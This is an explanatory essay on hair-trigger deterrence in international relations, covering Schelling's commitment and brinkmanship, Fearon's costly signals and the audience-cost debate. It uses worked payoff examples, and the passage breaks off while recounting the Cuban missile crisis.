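# Hair-trigger deterrence: looking ready to act without wanting to act

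## The threat its maker does not want to carry out

Deterrence means persuading another party not to do something by threatening a harmful response. Governments have always practised it, but most of the theory dates from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s, when strategists had to explain how a state could get any use out of nuclear weapons whose use might destroy it too. Many threats are easier to explain because their makers are willing to carry them out, as when a shopkeeper threatens to call the police on a thief. In hair-trigger deterrence, the response would hurt the party making the threat about as badly as its target, so that party wants to look ready to act but hopes never to do so.

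In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1966) wrote that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California. He had, however, heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France, or that American missiles would strike Russia on France's behalf. Washington could announce that it intended to do so, but announcing an intention does not make it real, and "if it is true, saying so does not always make it believed". A threat's credibility is the probability the target assigns to the defender carrying it out if the target defies it. Threats to defend one's own homeland are mostly credible already, while a state has to make its threats on behalf of other places credible.

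Ten years earlier, Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had defined the difficulty more exactly. A firm that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does so is only reporting its own incentives. The difficulty arises when the maker of a threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after it. The maker may still want to commit itself to act, because the threat serves its purpose and carrying it out does not: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, adds that a threat burdens its maker only if it fails, whereas a promise does so only if it succeeds. A believed threat of mutual disaster therefore places very little burden on its maker until somebody defies it.

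### Deterring and compelling, punishing and denying

Compellence is Schelling's word for using a threat to make another party do something or undo what it has done. *The Art of Commitment* explains how it differs from deterrence with an example about cars. A driver who parks across a road deters others, who must decide whether to collide with him. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder job, because he must go too fast to stop while still leaving the other driver time to get out of the way. The deterrer can wait indefinitely after parking, but the compeller has to start something and set a deadline, or the target can stall. The compeller's demand is also vaguer ("go back" doesn't specify how far), and giving in is more humiliating because everyone can see it happen.

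In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American warnings had failed to deter the Soviet Union from placing missiles in Cuba, so President Kennedy had to compel it to remove them. He chose a naval blockade, which recovered some of the advantages of deterrence. Once the American ships were in position, they could wait, and the Soviet government had to decide whether its freighters would continue into the blockade.

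On paper, compellence has a worse record than deterrence. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025), a summary from Columbia University's China and the World Program (CWP) of a chapter by the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, puts compellence's historical success rate at only 35%. A comparable figure for deterrence would be much harder to trust, because a party that doesn't act can always claim that it never meant to. *Outline of Lecture 8*, a set of course notes on coercion, lists as one difference between the two that it is hard to know whether deterrence was the reason for a success.

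Threats also differ in how they deter. A target threatened with punishment can take what it wants but expects to suffer for it afterwards, while one threatened with denial expects the attempt to fail. Denial is usually easier to believe, because a defender under attack generally wants to resist anyway, whereas punishing an attacker that has already won does not recover what was lost. The two overlap in practice, because resistance that cannot win may still do the attacker enough harm that the conquest is not worth it. In Schelling's example, the Swiss of the fifteenth century earned a useful reputation partly by the way they lost battles.

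### What "hair trigger" can mean

A hair trigger on a gun fires at a very light touch. In deterrence, the phrase mixes up speed, sensitivity and appearance, but a defender can have any one without the others.

Speed is how soon a response can start once someone has decided on it. During the Cold War, the United States kept a significant share of its strategic bombers in the air at all times. Under the "fail-safe" procedure that Slantchev describes, crews in a crisis would fly to holding points outside Soviet territory, wait there for an explicit order to attack, and return home if none came. The bombers could start an attack soon after receiving the order, but would not attack because of a suspicious radar echo alone.

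Sensitivity is how little evidence it takes to set off the response. A warning system has to detect even a scattered attack that lacks an obvious mass of missiles and bombers. Slantchev points out that a system sensitive enough to do that will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling out of orbit. A sensitive response does not have to be fast, since a government could resolve to retaliate on mere suspicion and still take a month to act.

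A state can also merely look as if it would act automatically. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling recounted the scene and remarked that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles to fire at Washington at the time.

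The distinction matters because appearance does the deterring, while real speed and real sensitivity cause the accidents.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a challenger is thinking of seizing something a defender holds, and the defender has announced that it will punish a seizure. The payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger holds back | 0 | 0 |
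| Challenger seizes, defender yields | +10 | −10 |
| Challenger seizes, defender punishes | −100 | −100 |

We can solve a game like this by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. The defender moves last. By then the challenger has seized the prize, and the defender can lose 10 by yielding or 100 by punishing, so it yields. Its earlier threat changes neither number. The challenger can work this out in advance, so it seizes the prize and gains 10 instead of holding back and getting 0. The bare threat fails, and a harsher punishment would not help as long as the defender would lose more than 10 by carrying it out. Schelling noticed that once such a threat has failed, both sides would like to see it dropped, and the challenger can count on that.

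This conclusion depends on the challenger being sure of the defender's numbers and of its good sense. Suppose instead that the challenger puts the chance of punishment at p. Seizing is then worth

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p,

which turns negative once p exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. A defender whose threat is far more likely than not to be empty can still deter, provided the challenger sees roughly one chance in eleven that it is real. For any gain G and loss L the threshold is G/(G + L).

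The formula does not include the defender's own loss. Pedestrians who step out in front of trucks against the lights rely on this, because the driver brakes even though the pedestrian would be hurt much more. Slantchev rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than it hurts the party carrying it out. The defender's loss matters only through its effect on p, since a challenger that knows the defender would lose 100 by punishing it has good reason to set p low. Raising the challenger's loss to 1,000 cuts the threshold to about 1%, but a bigger punishment may also lower p. In Schelling's view, a threat can be too large only when its size makes it unbelievable, which is a serious exception if the threat is atomic war over a small misdemeanour.

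A challenger can also take the prize gradually instead of in a single clear seizure. If it takes ten slices worth 1 each, for example, the defender has to choose at every step between losing 1 and losing 100. This is usually called salami tactics. Schelling was sure that a child invented them. In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts only its feet in.

### The belief and the real chance

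The 9% concerns what the challenger believes. The real chance that the defender would punish is a separate number, q. If the challenger goes ahead anyway, the defender expects to lose 10 + 90q, which is 10 if it would never punish, 19 if it would punish one time in ten, and 100 if it is certain to punish. So the defender wants p high and q low.

How low the chance of punishment should be depends on how often deterrence fails. With no believable threat, the defender always loses 10. A defender that has bound itself to punish does better than that only if the chance of the challenger seizing anyway is below 10%. If the real chance of punishment is one in ten, and the challenger knows it, the defender does better as long as the chance of a seizure is below about 53% (10/19). This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the weaker threat, which would not deter a challenger that values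 the prize at 12 instead of 10. The gap is still large, and it grows if the defender might also punish by mistake when the challenger has done nothing.

Methods of making a threat believable differ in how far apart they can keep p, the target's belief that the threat will be carried out, and q, the real chance that it will be. A pure bluff keeps q at zero and works only until the target finds out. A commitment, at the other extreme, is a step taken in advance that removes the option of not carrying out the threat, or attaches a penalty to that option, so it raises p by raising q. Schelling argues for accepting the higher q because true things are easier to prove than false ones. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, then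 shows the seller the bet, so he no longer needs to pretend.

Even words can close some of the gap. Kennedy declared in his Cuba address of 22 October 1962 that any nuclear missile launched from the island would bring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union. Schelling thought this threat was probably inconsistent with the administration's own policy of proportionate responses. He also thought that just making it must have made all-out war somewhat more likely after a single explosion, so a speech that may have been meant to change p also changed q.

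### Chicken

In the example the challenger moves first and the defender responds, but in the game of chicken both sides choose at the same time. Two drivers race straight at each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses face, and if neither swerves, both die. Slantchev analyses a crisis with this structure. If one side stands firm and the other backs down, the firm side gets 1 and the other gets −1. Both get 0 if both back down and −5 if neither does.

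Each side wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so neither choice is always best. In the solution that treats both alike, each side stands firm 20% of the time, disaster follows in 4% of encounters, and each side's average payoff is −0.2. Slantchev then gives one side an extra move at the start: it may destroy its own means of backing down in view of the other, as armies used to burn the bridges behind them. The opponent now gets −1 if it backs down and −5 if it stands firm, so it backs down. The side that removed its own option to retreat gets 1, which is 1.2 more than its average payoff without the extra move.

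That is why each driver wants the other to see that he cannot swerve. Schelling used a term from accident law, the "last clear chance", for the last moment at which one party could still have prevented the collision. A driver gains an advantage by leaving that chance to his opponent, but loses it if the opponent fails to notice in time or has just done the same thing. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post, each of whom signs a binding offer before the other's letter arrives. Their offers are incompatible and neither can back down, so the sale fails, whereas two drivers in the same position would die.

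Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis as a chicken game that unfolds over time. They treat it as the classic case of brinkmanship, in which one side deliberately creates a risk of disaster for both sides that lasts until the other gives way.

### Questions to put to such a threat

Anyone designing or judging a threat of this kind can take the problems in order.

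1. **Once the target has defied the threat, would its maker still want to carry it out?** Backward induction gives the answer. If it is yes, as with many threats of denial, the maker mainly has to make itself understood. If it is no, the remaining questions apply.
2. **What would make the target believe it anyway?** The maker might bluff, stake its reputation, cultivate a name for being unreasonable or hand the decision to a machine. Each of these needs checking for what it does to the real chance of acting as well as to the belief.
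3. **How much risk is enough?** In the example, anything much above 9% buys little extra deterrence against that particular challenger, and may cost a great deal if deterrence fails. The maker seldom knows the challenger's numbers, though, so some margin is sensible.
4. **What could set the response off by mistake?** A false alarm is a warning that the condition for the response has been met when it has not. The faster and more sensitive the arrangement, the more a false alarm matters.
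5. **Is the target safe if it complies?** "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the target also believes that stopping will save it. That second half is the assurance, and people tend to neglect it. In War on the Rocks' *The Coercive Assurance Dilemma* (2025), a podcast episode, the political scientist Reid Pauly discusses why it can be as hard to make a promise believable as a threat. A target that expects the blow whatever it does has no reason to hold back, and may have a reason to strike first.

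## Proving resolve by paying in advance or making retreat costly

A defender has good reason to say it will fight even if it would back down, so a challenger learns little from the statement. The challenger needs to know the defender's resolve, meaning how much the defender would bear rather than give way, and usually only the defender knows that. To prove its resolve, the defender has to do something that would not be worth doing if it were going to yield.

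In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can show resolve. It can send a sunk-cost signal, which means spending money in advance that it can't recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by making a public threat. The threat may involve no expense at the time, but it exposes the leader to an audience cost, the penalty that domestic or foreign observers impose if the leader backs down.

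*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of paying in advance. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO put about 40,000 troops under its own command in the eastern part of the alliance and more than 100,000 on heightened alert. Its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said this was to send "a very clear message to Moscow". The alliance had to pay for the deployment whether or not Russia meant to attack a member.

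### Fearon's comparison, and what mobilising adds

Fearon compared tying hands with sinking costs in a game-theoretic model and found that tying hands gives the defender a higher payoff on average. A state that mobilises has spent the money even if nobody was going to attack. A defender that ties its hands suffers an audience cost only if the challenger attacks and the defender then retreats, and it will not retreat if it has tied its hands tightly enough.

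The drawback of tying one's hands is a higher risk of war. Some challengers will attack even a defender that they know will fight. A defender that has tied its hands may then go to war over something it never thought worth a war, when it could otherwise have yielded.

Real military moves seldom fit either type cleanly. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising both sinks costs and ties hands, because a government must pay for it whether or not it fights, and it improves the chance of winning. Suppose a government values a province at 10 and a war would cost it 6, win or lose. With an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so the government would rather yield. If mobilising raises its chance to 70%, fighting is worth 7 − 6 = +1, so it would rather fight. The cost of mobilising doesn't affect this decision because the government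 has already paid it. Mobilising can thus lead a defender to fight rather than yield by making fighting more attractive, and an audience cost can do the same by making retreat worse.

In his later book *Military Threats*, Slantchev argues that states can therefore often win concessions by moving forces without running a higher risk of war, because opponents have more reason to back down from a stronger state. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation at Purdue University, reaches a similar conclusion, that spending on preparedness also protects a state if deterrence fails and can be a better choice than tying its hands. *Mobilization Follies in International Relations* (2019) is more pessimistic. A state that mobilises publicly in order to bargain gains a temporary military advantage, and because it can recover some of what it spent by using that advantage in a war, the mobilisation can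 lead to fighting instead of negotiations.

A little evidence suggests that making retreat harder matters more than spending in advance. Abigail Post's 2014 master's thesis, *Strength in Signals*, distinguished between land, naval and air demonstrations of force in coercive crises. Expense alone did not change the outcomes, but demonstrations that also made it harder for the state to back down won more compliance.

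### What a believable signal costs

Sawada and colleagues work through a numerical example in which a challenger wants something the defender holds. The defender values it at 3 if it is resolved and at 0.8 if it is not, and only the defender knows which. The defender would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would reduce the defender's payoff by 1.5 and the challenger's by 0.4. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 to a resolved defender and 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 to an unresolved one. Yielding is worth 0 to both types, so only the resolved defender fights.

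The challenger's value for the prize, v, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.5. If the challenger is sure the defender will fight, attacking is worth 0.4v − 0.4, so it attacks only when v is above 1. Certain resistance therefore deters 40% of challengers. A challenger that is sure the defender will yield always attacks. In the earlier example, a 9% chance of punishment was enough to deter because the punishment was much more ruinous.

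An unresolved defender that passes for a resolved one keeps a prize worth 0.8 in the 40% of cases where the challenger holds back, a gain of 0.32. To stand out, a resolved defender must therefore give up at least 0.32 before the challenger decides, or the unresolved one would gain by copying it. The resolved defender is willing to do this because being recognised is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.38 to it. That leaves 1.06 after the signal, compared with 0.3 if the challenger takes it for an unresolved one.

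With an audience cost, the bluffer still gains 0.32 from the challengers that hold back, but the other 60% attack, forcing it to retreat and incur the cost. Bluffing stops being worthwhile once 60% of the audience cost equals 0.32, so the cost must be about 0.53. In general, the sunk cost has to be F × w and the audience cost F × w / (1 − F), where F is the share of challengers that certain resistance deters and w is the unresolved defender's value for the prize. The audience cost must be larger because a bluffer incurs it only if attacked. But nobody actually incurs it, because only resolved defenders make the threat, and they fight if attacked. They therefore keep the full 1.38.

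That result depends on leaders being able to create an audience cost of 0.53. Suppose they can manage only 0.2, and that half of all defenders are resolved. In the model's solution, every resolved defender then makes the threat, and so do 40% of the unresolved ones. About 71% of threats come from resolved defenders, and a threat deters only 20% of challengers instead of 40%. The chance of war rises from 30% to 40%, because challengers that would have left alone a defender they knew was resolved now test the threat, and some of them face a resolved defender.

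Very large audience costs also cause wars through Fearon's lock-in. Suppose the challenger's value runs only up to 1.5, so that certainty of resistance deters two challengers in three. An unresolved defender would now want to create an audience cost above 1.02 if it could. Backing down would then hurt it more than fighting, so it would fight, and challengers would treat it as resolved. It would keep 0.8 two times in three and suffer a war worth −1.02 the rest of the time. That averages about 0.19, more than the 0 it would get by admitting weakness. But if half of all defenders are unresolved, the chance of war doubles from one in six to one in three.

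### A rule about signals

Sawada and colleagues propose a third design, in which a government commits to a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule assigns each level of resolve an act that the challenger can see. When the dispute arises, the government learns its resolve and performs the assigned act. The rule dictates only this signal, so the government remains free to fight or yield.

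This makes the signal much less costly. Without a rule, the signal has to cost enough to deter imitators, but under a rule an unresolved government cannot imitate, so the act only has to be visibly different from doing nothing. In the example, the smallest nonzero cost of any available act is 0.1, so a resolved defender bears a cost of at most 0.1 instead of 0.32.

For a defender that is as likely to be resolved as not, the model's formulas give these results, with challengers' values again running up to 2.5:

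| How the defender signals | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No signal at all | 0.35 | 44% |
| Public threat, audience cost at most 0.1 | 0.31 | 44% |
| Public threat, audience cost at most 0.2 | 0.42 | 40% |
| Sunk cost of 0.32, no rule | 0.53 | 30% |
| Sunk cost of 0.1 under a rule | 0.64 | 30% |
| Public threat, audience cost 0.53 or more | 0.69 | 30% |

A big enough audience cost still does best, and the rule comes second. An audience cost of only 0.1 is worse than none. Because the penalty is so small, unresolved defenders always bluff. A threat therefore carries no information, but the bluffers still incur the penalty when a challenger attacks. They still make threats because staying quiet would make them look weak.

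The rule also implies that a costly act can signal weakness. Since the two acts only have to differ, the defender saves money by assigning the costly one to whichever type is rarer. Suppose the defender is 80% likely to be resolved. If the resolved type burns 0.1, the average cost is 0.08. If the unresolved type burns it instead, the average cost is 0.02, and the challenger learns just as much, because doing nothing now signals a willingness to fight. Similarly, an office where most people turn up every day might ask only the absent to phone in.

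The unresolved defender does badly under this reversed rule, because it loses 0.1 by announcing that it will yield and then yields. A government would accept such a rule only in advance, while it still expects to be the resolved type.

### Could a state bind itself to such a rule?

Under the proposal, a country with a strong rule of law could pass a law requiring its agencies to take certain costly steps under certain conditions, or it could have an automated system assess its resolve and carry out the steps. Sawada and colleagues point to existing arrangements that could be built on. The American DEFCON scale ties threat levels to set measures of military readiness, and federal regulations on "graduated mobilization response" describe planned, stepwise mobilisation as part of deterrence.

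Their best historical evidence also exposes a weakness. During the Cuban missile crisis, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy's advisers that the Russians would know immediately if the United States lowered its alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of bombers' spare parts. So the signal was visible and costly, as the theory requires. But McNamara was advising on whether to lower the alert that day, so the system had not really bound the government. DEFCON also responds to the level of threat, which differs from how much the government cares about the dispute.

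Measuring resolve is harder, because someone has to determine whether the government is resolved before applying the rule. If the evidence is public, such as a vote in parliament, the challenger can see it too, and the signal adds nothing. If the only evidence is the leader's private judgement, the leader can misreport it. The rule therefore needs an official or a machine that can see what the challenger can't and doesn't take orders from the leader. Few governments would want either involved in a decision about war, even if it controlled only the signals.

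The leader would also have good reason to cheat. An unresolved government that broke the ordinary rule could burn 0.1 and expect to gain 0.32. The temptation is stronger under the reversed rule, because a government that obeyed would burn 0.1 and invite attack, when it could do nothing and expect to gain the same 0.32.

Even rare cheating can remove most of the rule's benefit. Suppose half of all governments are resolved, the ordinary rule applies, and an unresolved government evades it one time in ten. The costly act then comes from a resolved government ten times in eleven, but it deters only 32% of challengers instead of 40%. The defender's average payoff falls from 0.64 to 0.54, when it could have had 0.53 without any rule. Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment to future research, along with the chance that an adversary misreads acts that look too much alike. Both matter a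 great deal because the rule's advantage comes from using the least costly act that a rival can notice. For now, the rule seems more useful as an explanation of why preplanned responses might help than as a policy a government could adopt.

### Do audiences punish empty threats?

The case for tying hands depends on whether audience costs exist and how large they are. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, offered the first direct evidence, using experiments within public opinion surveys. Such experiments tell some respondents about a leader who stays out of a foreign crisis, and others about a leader who threatens to use force and then does not. The audience cost is the difference in approval between the two. Tomz found audience costs across a wide range of conditions, and they were larger when the leader had escalated further before backing down. Respondents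 explained their disapproval by citing the leader's inconsistency, lost credibility and general incompetence.

These answers fit the usual explanation, that citizens want to protect their country's reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes a later experiment that complicates this explanation. The researchers told some American respondents that the leader was their own president and others that the leader was foreign. Americans have no national reputation at stake when a foreign leader backs down, but they disapproved anyway. The measured audience cost was smaller for foreign leaders, though almost entirely because respondents also thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out. People may simply dislike leaders who say one thing and do another.

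A challenger also cannot tell from a gap in approval whether the leader would rather fight than suffer it. Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, made this objection to Tomz's experiments, which did not compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. They ran two large survey experiments on representative samples and measured presidential approval after every crisis outcome, including war. This is the right comparison because, in the numerical example, an audience cost of 0.53 is enough to discourage bluffing, but an unresolved defender needs one of 1.02 before it would fight.

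Survey respondents are also told directly about the broken threat, which voters following the news may miss. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in real crises instead. From democracies' threats against authoritarian states since 1945, they chose cases that ought to suit the theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum backed by a show of force. They then traced what leaders and publics said and did, looking most closely at the 1956 Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Indian War, and the Iran hostage crisis.

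Snyder and Borghard found hardly any sign of the mechanism. Leaders avoided threats that would lock them in. Publics cared about a policy's merits, and about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat, but much less about whether a leader's actions matched earlier statements. Authoritarian targets did not seem to reason about their opponents' voters in the way the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard could not find a decisive case, in which a public opposed using force, heard its leader threaten force anyway, and then punished the leader for not following through. They class Suez, their clearest ultimatum, as a case in which the threatening government backed down and its public did not punish it.

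Cases that seem to support the theory can have other explanations. When Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's hard-line correspondence. Some scholars have read this as deliberate hand-tying. Snyder and Borghard answer that the British public and much of the cabinet were already demanding a hard line, while Salisbury himself leaned towards flexibility. A leader facing such a public will suffer for backing down even if he has made no public threat.

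Audience costs are hard to see when they work. In the numerical example, nobody incurs the audience cost of 0.53, because no unresolved defender risks it. A historian looking for leaders whose publics had punished them would find none and might wrongly conclude that the cost did not exist. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this objection, but note that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and the consequences are then visible. They also searched for private worries about punishment, which should appear in the records even when no punishment followed.

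In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), Marc Trachtenberg likewise concluded that the historical evidence counted against the theory. In their reply, *Still Looking for Audience Costs* (2012), Gartzke and Lupu shared some of these doubts but thought that tracing decisions through historical cases was a much weaker test than Trachtenberg believed.

Looking back on this literature, Sawada and colleagues find reasonable evidence that audience costs exist but weaker evidence that they are large enough to commit a state to fight. They refer readers to Hiroyuki Hoshiro's review *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory* (2026) and to Shiping Tang's 2026 meta-analysis, which uses Bayesian logic to combine evidence from case studies. On this reading, the experiments and the histories are compatible, because voters think somewhat less of a leader who makes an empty threat, but the effect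 ("A Penny, Not a Pound" in Snyder and Borghard's subtitle) is usually small compared with everything else they want from foreign policy.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, point out that a penalty for backing down, however real at home, cannot work as a signal unless people in the target state recognise it. A party that plans to rely on tied hands should ask who would punish it for backing down and whether its opponent knows about them.

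### How bluffing shows

Nobody bluffs in Fearon's model, because the resolved side always chooses a signal too costly for a bluffer to copy. Fearon noted that real leaders often say something vaguely menacing and later back down, which he called "inconsistent with the model in an interesting way". Slantchev's model of mobilisation does allow bluffing, as does Sawada and colleagues' model when audience costs are small. In the latter, a bluffer makes exactly the same threat as a resolved defender, so only an attack can expose the bluff. In the example with audience costs capped at 0.2, about 29% of threats are bluffs.

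Actual threats vary more, and their wording carries some information about resolve. Snyder and Borghard draw on a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing (1977), which found no case of a threat that created a commitment its maker did not already have. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" far more often than they named a military response. Those who issued a clear ultimatum were almost always already resolved to fight, and some wanted a justification for attacking. Pure bluffs were extremely rare and were ambiguously worded, like Germany's threat to France over Morocco in 1905. An explicit threat is therefore good evidence of resolve, but a vague one is only weak evidence of a bluff, since resolved leaders mostly speak vaguely too.

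Leaders have sensible reasons to keep their threats vague. In a crisis, a leader is trying both to frighten the opponent and to find out how much risk the opponent will run. A clear threat is more frightening, but it commits the leader before the opponent responds. The Eisenhower administration's promise to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing" kept nearly every option open. But vague threats are less convincing because leaders can easily abandon them.

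An opponent can partly judge beforehand how easily a leader could abandon a threat by looking for the excuses its wording leaves available. The leader may be able to say that the threat did not cover the opponent's move, or that a minor gesture such as boycotting the Olympics has already carried it out. New information can also justify backing down. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. In a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2009), audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down prudent. A threat that depends on disputed intelligence therefore gives the leader a way to back down, whether or not the leader planned to use it.

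## Threatening a risk of disaster instead of a deliberate act

Sunk costs and audience costs help a defender show that it would choose to fight. They help much less when fighting means nuclear war, because hardly any penalty for backing down could make a leader prefer war. To get around this, Schelling (1960) proposed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a party that would never choose disaster can still start a process that may end in disaster, and leave the other side to stop it by giving way.

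His simplest example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe him, but will have a reason to row if he starts rocking the boat. He can do this without being willing to drown, as long as he is willing to run a small risk of it. He has to actually rock the boat, because talking about tipping it puts nobody in danger.

Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Even the leader who makes such a threat cannot be sure of the outcome. The uncertainty might come from an accident, a false alarm or somebody's panic, or from the ordinary working of government, where a hurried decision can depend on who is in the room and what a subordinate does with delegated authority. Such a threat is easy to confuse with a vague one, but a leader who says "we may retaliate" usually means that he will decide when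 the time comes, and the opponent can guess what he will prefer then.

Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of such a risk. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm. A climber roped to an opponent can frighten him by walking down it, because the climber might slip however hard he tries not to. If the brink were a sharp edge with firm ground behind it, the climber could only threaten to jump, and his opponent wouldn't believe him.

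This kind of threat also stays credible after an opponent defies it. A leader who threatens certain war and then does nothing shows everybody that he was bluffing, but if he creates only a small risk of war, they learn very little if no war comes. Surviving one round of Russian roulette is likewise no reason to think the game is safe.

Schelling applied the idea to the American troops stationed in Europe. People called them a trip wire, meaning that a Soviet attack on them would set off all-out war. Schelling thought they were more like a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the danger grew as an attacker advanced. On this view, the West could deter an invasion by threatening a limited war it expected to lose, because any such war might get out of hand. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models the same danger. Its states may fight a conventional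 war over something they both want, but the war could escalate by accident into a nuclear exchange. The political scientist Robert Powell studied a related problem, that using more military power may also mean running more risk. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), he found that a challenger uses less power the more likely the defender is to be the more resolved side.

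### How much risk each side will bear

In the running example, a challenger gains 10 by seizing a prize, the defender loses 10 by giving it up, and each loses 100 in a disaster. Suppose the challenger has seized the prize and the defender can start a confrontation that ends in disaster with probability r.

If the defender yields, it loses 10. If it stands firm and the challenger then gives the prize back, the defender loses 100 × r on average. Standing firm is better as long as r is below 10%.

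The challenger can give the prize back and get 0, or keep it and hope that the defender drops the matter. It will accept a risk of disaster up to 9%, the same threshold we found earlier for a deliberate punishment, because it cares only about how likely the disaster is, not whether it comes from a decision or an accident.

So if both sides knew these limits, a risk between 9.1% and 10% would settle the dispute, because the defender would tolerate it and the challenger would not. Strategists call limits of this kind critical risks. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, gave them a firmer basis in game theory by modelling a crisis between two states that could destroy each other as a series of bargaining moves made with incomplete information.

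Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, showed that when neither side knows the other's resolve, the more resolved state, the one with the higher limit, may lose. A state may even become less likely to win as its resolve increases. Reducing misperception can also make a crisis less stable.

The side with slightly more resolve can lose if it is less confident that the other will give up, as a simplified calculation, much cruder than Powell's model, shows. The defender's limit of 10% and the challenger's limit of 9% assume that standing firm is sure to work. Suppose instead that each side is considering one last round of confrontation, after which it will give up if the other has not. The defender thinks the challenger has an even chance of giving up, so it will accept at most about a 5.3% risk of disaster. The challenger is 90% sure the defender will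 give up, so it will accept up to about 8.3%. If the round carries a 7% risk, the defender quits and the challenger wins.

### Starting the risk beforehand

Now suppose the defender ensures that any challenger that seizes and keeps the prize faces a 10% chance of disaster. Of the challengers the defender might meet, 70% tolerate a risk of at most 9%, so they give way. The other 30% tolerate risks of up to 20%, so they persist.

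The chance of disaster is then 30% × 10% = 3%. The defender loses nothing when a challenger gives way and 19 on average when one persists, the same as with the one-in-ten chance of punishment earlier. Its expected loss over all challengers is 0.3 × 19 = 5.7. Without the threat, every challenger would seize the prize and the defender would lose 10, so the threat is worth making.

But the threat is worth making only in advance. Once a challenger has persisted, the defender knows it is facing one of the 30%. It would then lose 19 on average by running the risk and 10 by calling it off, so a sensible defender would call it off. If the other 70% of challengers expected that, they would hold out too. So the defender has to start the risk beforehand, in a way the defender can't easily stop alone.

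Schelling imagined an ideal device for threatening a risk of disaster, a box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a known chance of setting off total war, and the box's owner can't stop it until the opponent complies. The more automatic the mechanism, the less an opponent gains by testing the owner's nerve. Governments have no such box, so they have to rely on moves that are hard to reverse, such as sending troops somewhere they can't quickly leave. A government that can reverse its move has only started a contest of nerves, though that may still be better than losing by default.

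### Why the smallest effective risk is best

In the example, the defender could raise the risk to just above 20%. All the challengers would then give way, and on those figures the defender would lose nothing. The defender has reason to choose a smaller risk only if something could go wrong.

First, some threats fail whatever their size. Schelling lists several reasons: the defender may have misjudged what the challenger wants, the challenger may not have understood the threat, or it may already have bound itself to go ahead. If a share P of challengers go ahead regardless and the rest have the 9% limit, the defender's expected loss is

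P × (10 + 90r),

provided that r is above 9%. When P is 15%, the defender loses 2.85 at a risk of 10%, 4.3 at 21%, and 15 if disaster is certain. Certain punishment is worse than just yielding, and any risk above the 9% needed to deter is wasted. As Schelling put it, somebody who has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war against an opponent that can't stop still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding it.

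Disaster may also strike while the challenger is complying. Schelling's example is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver accelerates to a dangerous speed and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. They may crash before the hitchhiker can do so. The driver can use this threat only because the risk of a crash rises gradually with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to leave the road at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know that.

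Suppose that every challenger in the example has the 9% limit, and that the defender has to start the danger before the challenger can respond. This early period carries half the risk that the challenger would then face by holding on. The early risk has passed by the time the challenger can choose, so its limit is unchanged and it gives way to a threat of 10%. But that threat first brings a 5% chance of disaster, an average loss of 5 for the defender. A threat of 21% deters no better, and its average loss of 10.5 is worse than yielding. This is mainly a problem for compellence, where the danger has to start before the other side complies.

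### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 and 15 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to Dixit and colleagues, Kennedy's advisers at first seriously discussed only air strikes and invasion. On 20 October they voted 11 to 6 to begin with a blockade. Kennedy announced it on 22 October, and the navy began enforcing it two days later.

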